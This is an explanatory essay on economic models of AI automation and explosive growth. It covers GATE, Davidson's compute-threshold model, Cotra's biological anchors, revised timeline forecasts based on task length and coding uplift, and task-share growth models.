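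In a review that Epoch AI published, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether including inference (running a trained system) makes any difference to the results. According to the formula, it should make a large difference, reducing how much the largest training run must grow from its 2025 level before AI can do any new tasks from 4.9 to 2.4 orders of magnitude. This also undermines Epoch AI's reasoning for the gap, which placed the start of the ramp about a decade of compute growth away, because the adjustment for runtime compute cuts that distance in half.

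A physical limit on training may also make the threshold hard to reach. *GATE* lists among the weaknesses of its approach a finding by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. That range is in physical FLOP, whereas T is in effective FLOP (eFLOP). GATE caps improvements in algorithms at a factor of 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, so a run of 10^34 eFLOP needs at least 10^30 or 10^29 physical FLOP, depending on the cap. AGI in GATE therefore falls within the range where training may become very difficult, and the model cannot represent this.

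### From feasible tasks to digital workers

Extra runtime compute makes more tasks feasible, but it also makes them expensive. The number of digital workers on a task is the runtime compute allocated to it divided by what one worker needs. For task i, where i runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest, one worker needs the following amount of effective compute a year:

Compute per worker = max(1, C_i/C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9i)

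C_i is the training compute at which AI can do the task without extra thinking time. The first part of the formula is a penalty for using a system that had too little training for the task. The second part is the minimum compute needed to run the system. It rises from 10^15 eFLOP a year for the easiest tasks, a figure based on an early neural network for recognising handwritten digits, to 10^24 for the hardest, which is one or two orders of magnitude above an estimate for the human brain.

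In GATE, the world has 10^28 eFLOP a year available for running AI at the start of 2025. If all of it went to the easiest tasks, it would supply 10 trillion digital workers, about 3,000 for each of the 3.6 billion people in the world's labour force. On the hardest tasks, it would supply 10,000 digital workers in total, even if a system trained at T already existed. Runtime compute would have to grow by a factor of 360,000 to match the whole labour force on those tasks.

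The penalty makes the early days of AGI more expensive still:

| Largest training run (eFLOP) | Compute per digital worker on the hardest tasks (eFLOP a year) | Digital workers from the 2025 supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10^34 | 10^29 | 0.1 |
| 10^35 | 10^27 | 10 |
| 10^36 | 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 10^36.5 | 10^24 | 10,000 |

With 2025 chips and algorithms, one digital worker on the hardest tasks needs about $1 million of hardware at the minimum running cost, but $100 billion of hardware when AGI first becomes feasible. Nobody would pay $100 billion, so people will keep doing the hardest tasks unless chips and algorithms have improved enormously by then. In GATE, f = 1 means that AI can do every task, not that it does every task or is cheaper than a person.

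In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that AI companies usually charge the most per word for their largest models, while in GATE more training can only make a task cheaper to run. He thought the intended explanation might be that a larger model needs fewer steps to solve a problem, but he wanted to see this argued with numbers. GATE's formula has no term for the cost of running a bigger model. The omission matters little for hard tasks, where the penalty dominates, but GATE may understate the cost of using a frontier system for easy ones.

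Golub also objected to the idea that digital workers accumulate. He argued that chips, algorithms and software accumulate, while users switch running copies of a model on and off. This objection is mostly about wording, since GATE tracks the stock of chips and the efficiency of algorithms and calculates the number of digital workers from them each year.

### Paying for AGI before it arrives

At 2025 prices and efficiency, a year-long training run of 10^34 eFLOP would take hardware worth $10^16, about 90 times world output. To reach 10^34 eFLOP, the economy in GATE has to build more chips and pay for research that improves both chips and algorithms.

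The decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, chooses each year's spending and how to split compute between training and runtime. It aims to maximise the welfare of an average household, with future consumption discounted at 5% a year. The software starts with a guess at all the decisions over 160 years, calculates the resulting welfare, and adjusts the decisions step by step to raise it, then shows users the first 80 years.

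With full automation, machines would do much of the work that people worldwide are now paid $50 trillion a year to do, so the planner can justify an enormous investment to reach it even a year or two sooner.

Expanding the stock of compute over many years is also much cheaper than waiting until AGI is close, because faster expansion raises the price of every addition. Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. With the default values, increasing the stock of compute by 50% within a year costs 3.75 times what it would without this penalty for speed. Doubling it costs 10 times as much as it would without the penalty, and tripling it costs 39 times as much. For ordinary capital, doubling the stock within a year costs only 1.5 times the normal price.

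Money has less effect on research. Doubling the research budget speeds up progress in chips or algorithms by only about 10%, and progress slows as each approaches its assumed limit.

As a result, the planner starts by investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output (Potlogea and Ho 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). Epoch AI's figure for AI companies' actual spending in 2024 was about $200 billion. According to the announcement of *GATE*, the planner's investment comes largely out of ordinary capital and earns little at first. It pays for tasks that AI will be able to do years later.

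In Davidson's model, the threshold T matters to investors only through the 6% point on the curve that triggers wake-up. In GATE, T also determines how much the planner spends in 2025, when AI can do 10% of tasks and the ramp hasn't begun. The planner builds chips because full automation is coming, the chips bring the ramp closer, and output accelerates while people still do most tasks.

Potlogea and Ho cite several reasons why nobody invests $25 trillion, including uncertainty, expected regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and the possibility that the model is wrong in ways investors can see. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That evidence seems weak, because the planner's investment is justified only if the returns are as large and as early as they are in the model, and Potlogea and Ho reject the growth rates that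 these returns imply for the next few years.

### How fast output grows before full automation

With the default settings, annual output growth passes 20% when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30% when it can do 50–70%. The acceleration date thus comes well before AGI. This surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the remaining human tasks to hold output back for longer. The simulation also gives 23% growth in 2027, which they consider "extremely unlikely".

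The ceiling formula from the first section helps explain why 30% is enough. With σ at 0.61, raising f from 10% to 30% can multiply the labour composite by 1.9. Output scales with the composite to the power 0.65, so it can rise by about half if capital stays the same. If that rise takes a little over two years, output grows by 20% a year. On the default curve, going from 10% to 30% takes 1.3 OOM of effective compute, so the largest training run would have to grow a little less than fourfold a year over that period.

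Fourfold growth a year is within the existing trend. Epoch AI uses a trend of 5 OOM a decade for physical compute, or about threefold a year, and better algorithms roughly double effective compute on top of that. Once the economy is on the ramp, continuing this trend could produce growth of about 20% without an investment boom, which mainly determines how soon the ramp begins. The 20% figure is a rough upper limit because AI is expensive to run on tasks it has only just become able to do, so there are fewer digital workers than the ceiling formula assumes.

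Growth is fast at 30% automation because f is rising by 15 percentage points per OOM while compute grows quickly. A steeper or gentler ramp through the same point would give a different growth rate.

### What happens with more obstacles

Epoch AI built three optional additions to the model to make its results less extreme. When Potlogea and Ho switched on all three, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the 20th century. Growth still passed 30% around full automation. The additions therefore move the acceleration date from well before AGI to roughly the same time as AGI.

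One addition is the no-reallocation setting described in the first section. When f rises from 10% to 30% with capital unchanged, this setting reduces the possible gain in output from about 51% to 29%.

Another addition accounts for companies capturing only part of the benefit of their research. It divides research spending by a number called the R&D wedge, which Potlogea and Ho set to 10. Because research responds so weakly to money in GATE, a tenth of the spending still produces 72% of the progress, and AI investment in 2025 barely changes. Epoch AI's descriptions of this addition don't quite agree. According to the paper, the planner underestimates the returns to research and sticks to the resulting plan, while the true returns stay the same. According to the online documentation, the true returns fall too, which makes the addition more pessimistic than intended. The equation printed in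 both also lacks a factor of one over the wedge, so if it is read literally, a larger wedge makes extra research more attractive.

The last addition makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's run, the planner initially sees a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually do all of them. This uncertainty and the wedge together reduce AI investment in 2025 from 24% of world output to about 15%.

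However, every version of the GATE simulation eventually reaches full automation, so the pessimistic possibility is always false. The planner learns this when AI passes the level where it might have stalled. AI has already passed that level in the economy with 12% growth at 40% automation, so the planner's doubt should be over by then. The addition shows how fear of a plateau delays investment, but not what would happen if AI did plateau.

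Combining strong complementarity between tasks with workers who can't move between them would be a much tougher test. When workers can move, the ceiling on the labour composite rises at least as fast as 1/(1 − f), however essential each task is, because workers shift to the tasks that remain. This probably explains why Potlogea and Ho found that making tasks more complementary usually doesn't prevent a large acceleration. At the lowest σ GATE permits, about 0.17, raising f from 10% to 90% can multiply output by 5.5 if workers can move but only by 1.3 if they can't, leaving aside any growth in capital. If workers can't move, almost all of the gain from automation would therefore come with the last 10% of tasks, and explosive growth would have to wait until f was very close to 1.

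### Criticism from both directions

Economists have mostly found the results too extreme. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the online version on their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). They put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. They were more troubled that they could not produce a scenario without a takeoff. Even their most pessimistic settings gave 10% growth around 2030, and they argued that a useful model should allow for nothing dramatic happening.

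The definition of the gap partly explains this. With T at its maximum of 10^41, the ramp still starts at a training run of about 10^30.1, only 2 orders of magnitude beyond the default, and the planner is willing to spend a large part of world output to get there. But Benzell and Fradkin's objection is sound, because Epoch AI assumes that enough compute will automate any task and lets users vary only the amount required.

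They also reduced the gap from 55% to 40% of the remaining distance, which delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin found it suspicious that a parameter with so little evidence behind it could affect the results so strongly. But a one-year delay seems small for a change that moves the start of the ramp by 1.6 orders of magnitude. The short delay suggests that the simulated economy expands its compute extremely quickly, and that the investment assumptions deserve at least as much suspicion as the gap.

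Benzell would prefer a fixed saving rate that users can set. He thinks the planner's welfare calculation does little except determine how much the world saves, and does so unrealistically. People of different ages and incomes save differently, and automation on this scale would move most income from workers to owners of capital. Governments can also change national saving a great deal by running deficits. A fixed rate would be especially useful for studying how a milestone affects growth, because it would separate the effect of automation from the effect of anticipating it.

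Several critics focused on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Benzell objected to using the same σ for every pair of tasks, which makes trimming hedges and driving a bus as substitutable as washing hair and cutting it. He argued that most tasks may be easy to substitute but the few that aren't will create the bottlenecks, so he advised users to choose a low value. Golub was more concerned that σ would probably change during the transition, since AI that helps experienced workers today might later supervise or replace them. He suspected that many of GATE's qualitative results would not hold if σ varied.

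People who expect rapid AI progress have the opposite complaint. Greenblatt's review for Epoch AI objected to "fatal assumptions" that effectively ignore AI much faster or better than people. He found that GATE's preset for the most aggressive 5% of outcomes was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely, though he had spent only about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it. He also noted that the model leaves out research experiments, which he believed then used more compute than either training or useful work.

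In GATE's research equations, progress depends on how many dollars the planner spends on research, with no separate role for AI researchers. Making algorithms improve ten times as fast would require about 14 million times as much research spending. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that, for this reason, GATE can't represent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms while the rest of the economy changes little. In GATE, that much software progress in a year would require output to grow by more than 1,000%. Davidson's model, where AI does a growing share of research, can represent this feedback loop much more easily.

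GATE also assumes that AI doesn't improve technology in the rest of the economy. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, stays constant. Epoch AI left out AI's effect on it partly because a model in which AI speeds up general research can easily produce growth without limit, and the planner can't compare plans that all lead to infinite consumption. Growth in GATE therefore comes only from building more digital workers and more capital, and Epoch AI expects models of this kind to show growth levelling off after full automation. So GATE may understate how fast growth could eventually become, even if it puts the acceleration too early by ignoring many practical delays.

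Potlogea and Ho argue that because GATE is criticized from both sides, nobody should be nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen. That conclusion is reasonable, but the errors don't necessarily cancel out. GATE omits delays such as the time needed to build robots, which mostly affect the early years, when it already gives 20% growth. It also omits feedback from research, which matters more later. GATE's acceleration date could therefore be far too early even if its long-run growth rates are too low.

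### The model in 2026

Epoch AI describes the simulations as conditional on the assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The method of solving the model can fail, particularly when users choose extreme values for σ, the gap, or the household's attitude to risk. Epoch AI advises anyone who gets a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

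When Epoch AI released GATE, it said it would soon publish a technical paper examining the model's predictions in more detail. According to the documentation, later versions will try to treat productivity growth more realistically. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, published in January 2026, lists GATE among the organisation's work from 2025 and describes it as a framework for exploring automation.

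The following month, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) used GATE to test a coding agent. The author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild the model's interactive website from the paper and the original page. It quickly produced a working site, but the simulated growth in world output was far lower than in the official version. The author called GATE's solver "clunky" and thought the job would take someone familiar with the paper several days. He gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first attempt by the end of 2026. The failure probably reflects the limits of early-2026 coding agents more than any fault in GATE, but it shows that the growth figures depend heavily on the details of the solver and can't be checked just by putting the published equations into a spreadsheet.

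## Where the threshold number comes from, and how evidence moves it

The biological anchors behind T in Davidson's model and GATE are estimates of the computation needed to train a powerful AI system, based on comparisons with the work done by human and animal brains. Ajeya Cotra developed them in 2020, when there was little AI automation to observe. Since then, forecasters have lowered T by several orders of magnitude, mostly based on what existing systems can do.

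### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks how much compute would train a "transformative" model with the algorithms of 2020. For most of the anchors, the answer is a product of three quantities:

Training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs per second of human-speed thought. Cotra sets it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. N is the number of training examples, which depends on the model's size. She puts that size at about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience the model needs before it can learn whether it did well. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word and may be months for running a research project.

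The horizon length H multiplies the total, so raising H from one second to four months adds seven orders of magnitude. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and treats short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors. She adds three anchors based on other biological quantities and gives each anchor a probability.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
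|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after seconds or minutes | about 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | below the medium-horizon figure | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
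| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | no estimate | 10% |

The weights below and above the medium-horizon anchor are equal, at 35% each, so the middle of Cotra's combined distribution lies near 3 × 10^34 or a little higher. Davidson's 10^36 and GATE's 10^36.5 are between one and two orders of magnitude above that, but still well within the distribution. Some upward adjustment makes sense if a model can transform the economy before it can do every cognitive task.

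Cotra also argued from economics that if a transformative model needed only slightly more compute than the largest training runs of the time, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. The same argument still applies, and each larger training run that fails to produce AGI raises the estimate of T.

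The anchors give a range of plausible values for T but little evidence about where in that range it lies. Cotra weighted them by judgment, and she says so. Her forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late, more because of her estimate of algorithmic progress than her threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change her dates. She and Davidson put algorithmic progress at roughly 30% a year, whereas the later estimate was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition and assumed a slower rate than it found, while warning that she had done very little research on the question.

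### Two much lower thresholds

Daniel Kokotajlo used the same framework with a median of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is about 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) below Davidson's figure and falls between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. When Davidson released his model, Kokotajlo entered this threshold, narrowed the FLOP gap from 4 OOM to 2, and raised the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5. In that run, AI could do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028.

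The lower threshold accounts for only part of this. In separate runs with T between 10^30 and 10^35, doubling the returns to software moved the latest date from 2044 to 2033.

In a 2025 LessWrong post, John Crox instead extrapolated from existing systems. He estimated that companies could use the AI of late 2024 to automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, with 2.5% as his central figure, and that these systems represented about 10^27 eFLOP. Assuming that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more eFLOP, he arrived at a T of 2 × 10^32.

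He also updated the growth of effective compute. Epoch AI's data showed physical training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient, for a combined rate of about twelvefold. Davidson's model had assumed 2.5-fold. Crox ran the two changes separately and together:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute only | late 2034 |
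| Lower T only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Average across Crox's scenarios | 2030 |

The breakdown shows that the lower threshold mattered at least as much as faster growth in the move to 2030, although Astral Codex Ten credits faster growth alone.

The 2.5% is the weakest number in the re-estimate, and Crox admits that it is hard to ground in data. He points to tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which late-2024 models matched human researchers who had about four hours to work on research engineering problems, but a test score like that doesn't translate into a share of tasks. He also measured automation in AI research and used that figure to set a threshold for the whole economy. Davidson expects AI research to be easier to automate than other work, so 2.5% of research tasks probably corresponds to a smaller share of all cognitive tasks, and therefore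 to a higher T.

### Working backwards from observed automation

How much does that error matter? Surprisingly little on Davidson's curve, where the size of the gap matters far more than the observed share.

If we observe 5% automation at an effective compute of C (in powers of ten) and the FLOP gap is G, rearranging the formula for the curve gives:

T = C + 9.5 × G/7

Suppose AI could do 5% of cognitive tasks at 10^26.5 eFLOP, a little below Crox's estimate for late 2024. The table gives the implied threshold and the years needed to reach it if effective compute grows at a constant rate with no extra help from AI.

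| FLOP gap | Implied T (eFLOP) | Years at 12-fold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM | 10^29.2 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 4 OOM | 10^31.9 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| 7 OOM | 10^36 | 8.8 | 23.9 |

Depending on the gap, the same observation supports a threshold close to Kokotajlo's, Crox's or Davidson's. The observed share has less effect. With a gap of 4 OOM, raising the share from 1% to 10%, Crox's full range, lowers T only from 10^32.4 to 10^31.4.

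The observation rules out some combinations of T, gap and curve. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can't do any tasks until effective compute reaches 10^30. Anyone who thinks AI could do even 1% of cognitive tasks in 2024 has to lower T, widen the gap, or change the curve. Crox lowered T and kept the gap, but could have kept T at 10^36 and widened the gap to 7 OOM on the same evidence.

The speed at which automation spreads is a second observation that could separate the two, because in principle it lets us measure the gap. On Davidson's curve, going from automating 5% of tasks to automating 10% takes one seventh of the gap. At twelvefold growth a year, that is about three months for a gap of 2 OOM, six months for 4 OOM and eleven months for 7 OOM.

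We would need to know the shares very accurately. Suppose the true gap is 7 OOM and automation rises from 5% to 10% as effective compute goes from 10^26.5 to 10^27.5, but researchers measure a rise from 4% to 12%. They would infer a gap of 4.7 OOM and a T of 10^33. Errors of one and two percentage points would have lowered the estimated threshold by a factor of 1,000.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve at low levels of automation. On the alternative curve described earlier, 5% automation always comes 1.4 OOM before 20%, and the three gaps imply thresholds of 10^29.9, 10^31.9 and 10^34.9. In GATE, f stays at 10% until the ramp begins, so we can't learn anything about T from observing a few per cent of automation, except that the ramp hasn't started.

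The parameters can also be checked against later forecasts. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year from 10^27 eFLOP, two years of growth would put the best systems of late 2026 at about 10^29.2 eFLOP. With Kokotajlo's original threshold and gap, Davidson's curve implies that AI could then do about 85% of all cognitive tasks. But in August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace programmers at a leading AI company was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Either T is higher than 3 × 10^29, the gap is wider, or effective compute has grown less than twelvefold a year. We would have to measure effective compute directly to know which.

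### Can one number still measure effective compute?

Physical compute used to be the easy part to measure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. A reply to that post notes that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

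GATE estimates that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest run would have reached about 7 × 10^26 FLOP by autumn 2026, at least seven times what most Claude models used. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP kept up with twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, algorithms must have improved about eightfold a year rather than threefold. This is only an illustration, since the starting figure is for a Google model and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But it shows that an outsider who knows only the size of a training run can no longer place a model on the automation curve.

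We could instead infer effective compute from how good the models are, but different measures of quality rank them differently. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

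oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets Anthropic's examples of loss beside scores on a capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Measured by loss, GPT-4.5 has the most effective compute of these OpenAI models. Measured by the index, it has less than o1.

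The index is the better guide to automation, because employers care about what a system can do after all its training. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have missed much of it.

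Converting an index score into FLOP requires an estimate of how much compute the algorithms of some base year would have needed to reach the same score, which nobody can measure experimentally for current systems. The result also depends on the base year. Crox uses 2022 algorithms and Davidson's report uses 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, their FLOP figures for the same threshold would differ by almost an OOM.

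Many algorithmic improvements also help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A training run of 10^25 FLOP with this technique then counts as either 1.1 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^25 eFLOP, depending on the scale at which we measure the gain. Davidson expects this to matter little for whether AI research will become self-accelerating, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months at similar scales. It seems to matter more for T, because a threshold of 10^36 FLOP in base-year algorithms refers to a training run many OOM larger than any on which researchers have compared old and new algorithms.

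So one number can still describe how fast a company's models are improving, as long as the company measures them the same way each time. It is a much less reliable measure of how far those models are from a threshold defined years earlier in different units.

### Task length as a replacement anchor

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses METR's time horizons in its model instead of the brain comparison. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

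The model still contains a compute threshold, but it derives the threshold from the horizon trend in three steps:

1. It converts the growth of time horizons over the years into growth per OOM of effective compute, using a simulated history in which only humans do the research.
2. It extends this relationship until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The effective compute at that point is the threshold.
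3. It fits an automation curve for coding tasks that reaches 100% at the threshold and matches how much AI speeds up programmers today.

Suppose that AI succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, and that an Automated Coder must be able to complete tasks that take one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That requires ten doublings, which take 40 months at four months each. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it rises by 3.6 OOM over those 40 months. If today's systems are at 10^29 eFLOP, the threshold for automated coding is therefore 10^32.6 eFLOP.

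The required task length matters less than one might expect. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one in early 2026. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

The shape of the trend matters much more. If each doubling in the example takes 10% less time than the one before, the ten doublings need only 2.3 OOM of effective compute, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, when the constant trend reaches a one-year horizon. If each doubling takes 10% more time, they need 5.7 OOM. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the parameter for this effect in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Its author considers this much sensitivity unjustified and built a model with 8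 parameters instead of 33.

The measurements have also become less precise as AI has improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR's tests contained few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

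A more basic objection is that the tests may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Closing a gap of that size would take about five doublings, which would delay the milestone by about 20 months at the recent pace. The delay would be longer if the internal horizon is growing more slowly, as Naam also finds at OpenAI.

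Still, an error of 20 months corresponds to about 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, whereas Cotra's three horizon-based anchors alone span 7. Time horizons are much better evidence than comparisons with brains about how far current AI is from automating coding, provided the trend doesn't bend sharply. But we can't use them to determine how long a horizon is needed to automate coding. Lifland and colleagues say it isn't even clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

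In August 2026 they therefore added two other ways of setting the threshold. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

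The choice of end point matters less here, since raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays arrival by only three or four months. The present uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave 4, which is probably too high. With the other estimates unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2029 if the present uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4. All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the inputs to each.

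The group's latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies on another kind of evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the group's most aggressive forecast from August had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

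They responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by that amount in November 2026. In half of these, an AI that companies would prefer to the best human researchers arrives by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May makes the dates later, because such a gradual rise implies slower growth. After weighing this against simpler extrapolations, every member of the group expected such an AI to arrive in 2027.

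Filtering in this way tests T, the gap and the returns to research together, so it can reject combinations of values that each look reasonable alone. It also makes the forecast depend heavily on one estimate about one company. At the bottom of METR's range, research accelerates 1.3-fold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which gives an AI speed-up of about 1.24, close to the figure the group used for May. The evidence comes from coding and AI research, so even a precise estimate would not show how much more compute AI needs for the economy's other cognitive tasks.

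## AGI as a share of tasks, with or without a remainder

Many growth economists leave compute out of their models and represent AGI as a value of f, the share of tasks automated, where f = 1 is full automation. Instead of estimating a training requirement, they have to decide how f changes over time and whether it ever reaches 1 or leaves a remainder of tasks to people.

### A share that follows an assumed path

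Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume a path for f rather than derive it from research effort, because they think economists don't yet know enough to do so. In their main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so f approaches 1 but never reaches it.

By the ceiling formula, growth settles at the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year, divided by (1 − σ). The simulation gives growth of 2% a year, which at σ = 0.3 means that machines take over 1.4% of the remaining tasks annually. After about 330 years, machines do 99% of tasks and growth is still 2%. Capital's share of income levels off at around a third because the goods machines make become so cheap. If AGI is defined as the automation of 99% of tasks, its arrival makes no difference to growth in this economy.

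Faster automation raises growth only up to a point. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues credit Pascual Restrepo with showing that if machines take over tasks quickly enough, capital's share of income approaches 100% and the economy behaves as if automation were complete. Machines are then the scarce input, and growth depends on how fast the economy can build them. If a unit of capital produces one unit of output a year, long-run growth can't exceed the investment rate minus the depreciation rate. An economy that invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year can therefore grow by at most 15% a year, half the 30% rate that counts as explosive.

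The outcome is different if technology also improves. In another of their simulations, productivity rises by 2% a year while f rises just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth then equals 2% plus f times the growth rate of capital. If capital grew as fast as output, growth would be 4% a year at f = 0.5 and 20% at f = 0.9, so growth can accelerate greatly while people still do some of the work.

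Once f reaches 1 in the production of goods, output is the productivity of machines multiplied by the number of machines. Growth equals productivity growth, plus the investment rate times productivity, minus depreciation. As productivity rises, growth rises without limit but is finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion. Suppose a machine produces its own value in output each year when automation is complete, and productivity then improves by 2% a year. With the same investment and depreciation rates as before, growth is 17% at first and takes another 25 years to pass 30%. Even an exact date for full automation can therefore be decades away from the acceleration date.

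Full automation of research is more powerful and produces a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. In the simplest version, the growth rate of ideas is the stock of ideas raised to a small positive power, φ. The time left until output becomes infinite is then 1/(φ × the current growth rate). With φ = 0.5, an economy growing at 2% a year has 100 years left, and one growing at 30% has less than seven. Growth can therefore look ordinary for most of a century on an explosive path.

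All of this assumes that σ is below 1. If σ equals 1, explosive growth doesn't require automating the last tasks. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output still becomes infinite at a finite date if a 1% increase in ideas raises output by more than 0.5%.

### Tasks ranked by complexity

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain the path of f by ranking tasks by complexity. They prefer to measure complexity as the runtime compute a machine needs to carry out the task, whereas T is a level of training compute. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do, and it grows exponentially at a rate the modeller chooses. The share of tasks with a complexity below the index is f.

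The tasks have to be very small for a fixed list to cover all work. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, planning a lecture, understanding students' questions and reading their faces. New kinds of work, such as writing prompts for AI systems, are new combinations of these tasks, so the list doesn't need to grow.

Whether AGI ever arrives depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, the index passes it at a finite date and f reaches 1. Otherwise, f only approaches 1. The argument for a maximum is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. Korinek and Suh add that a society may reserve some tasks for people, such as those of priests and judges, even when machines could do them.

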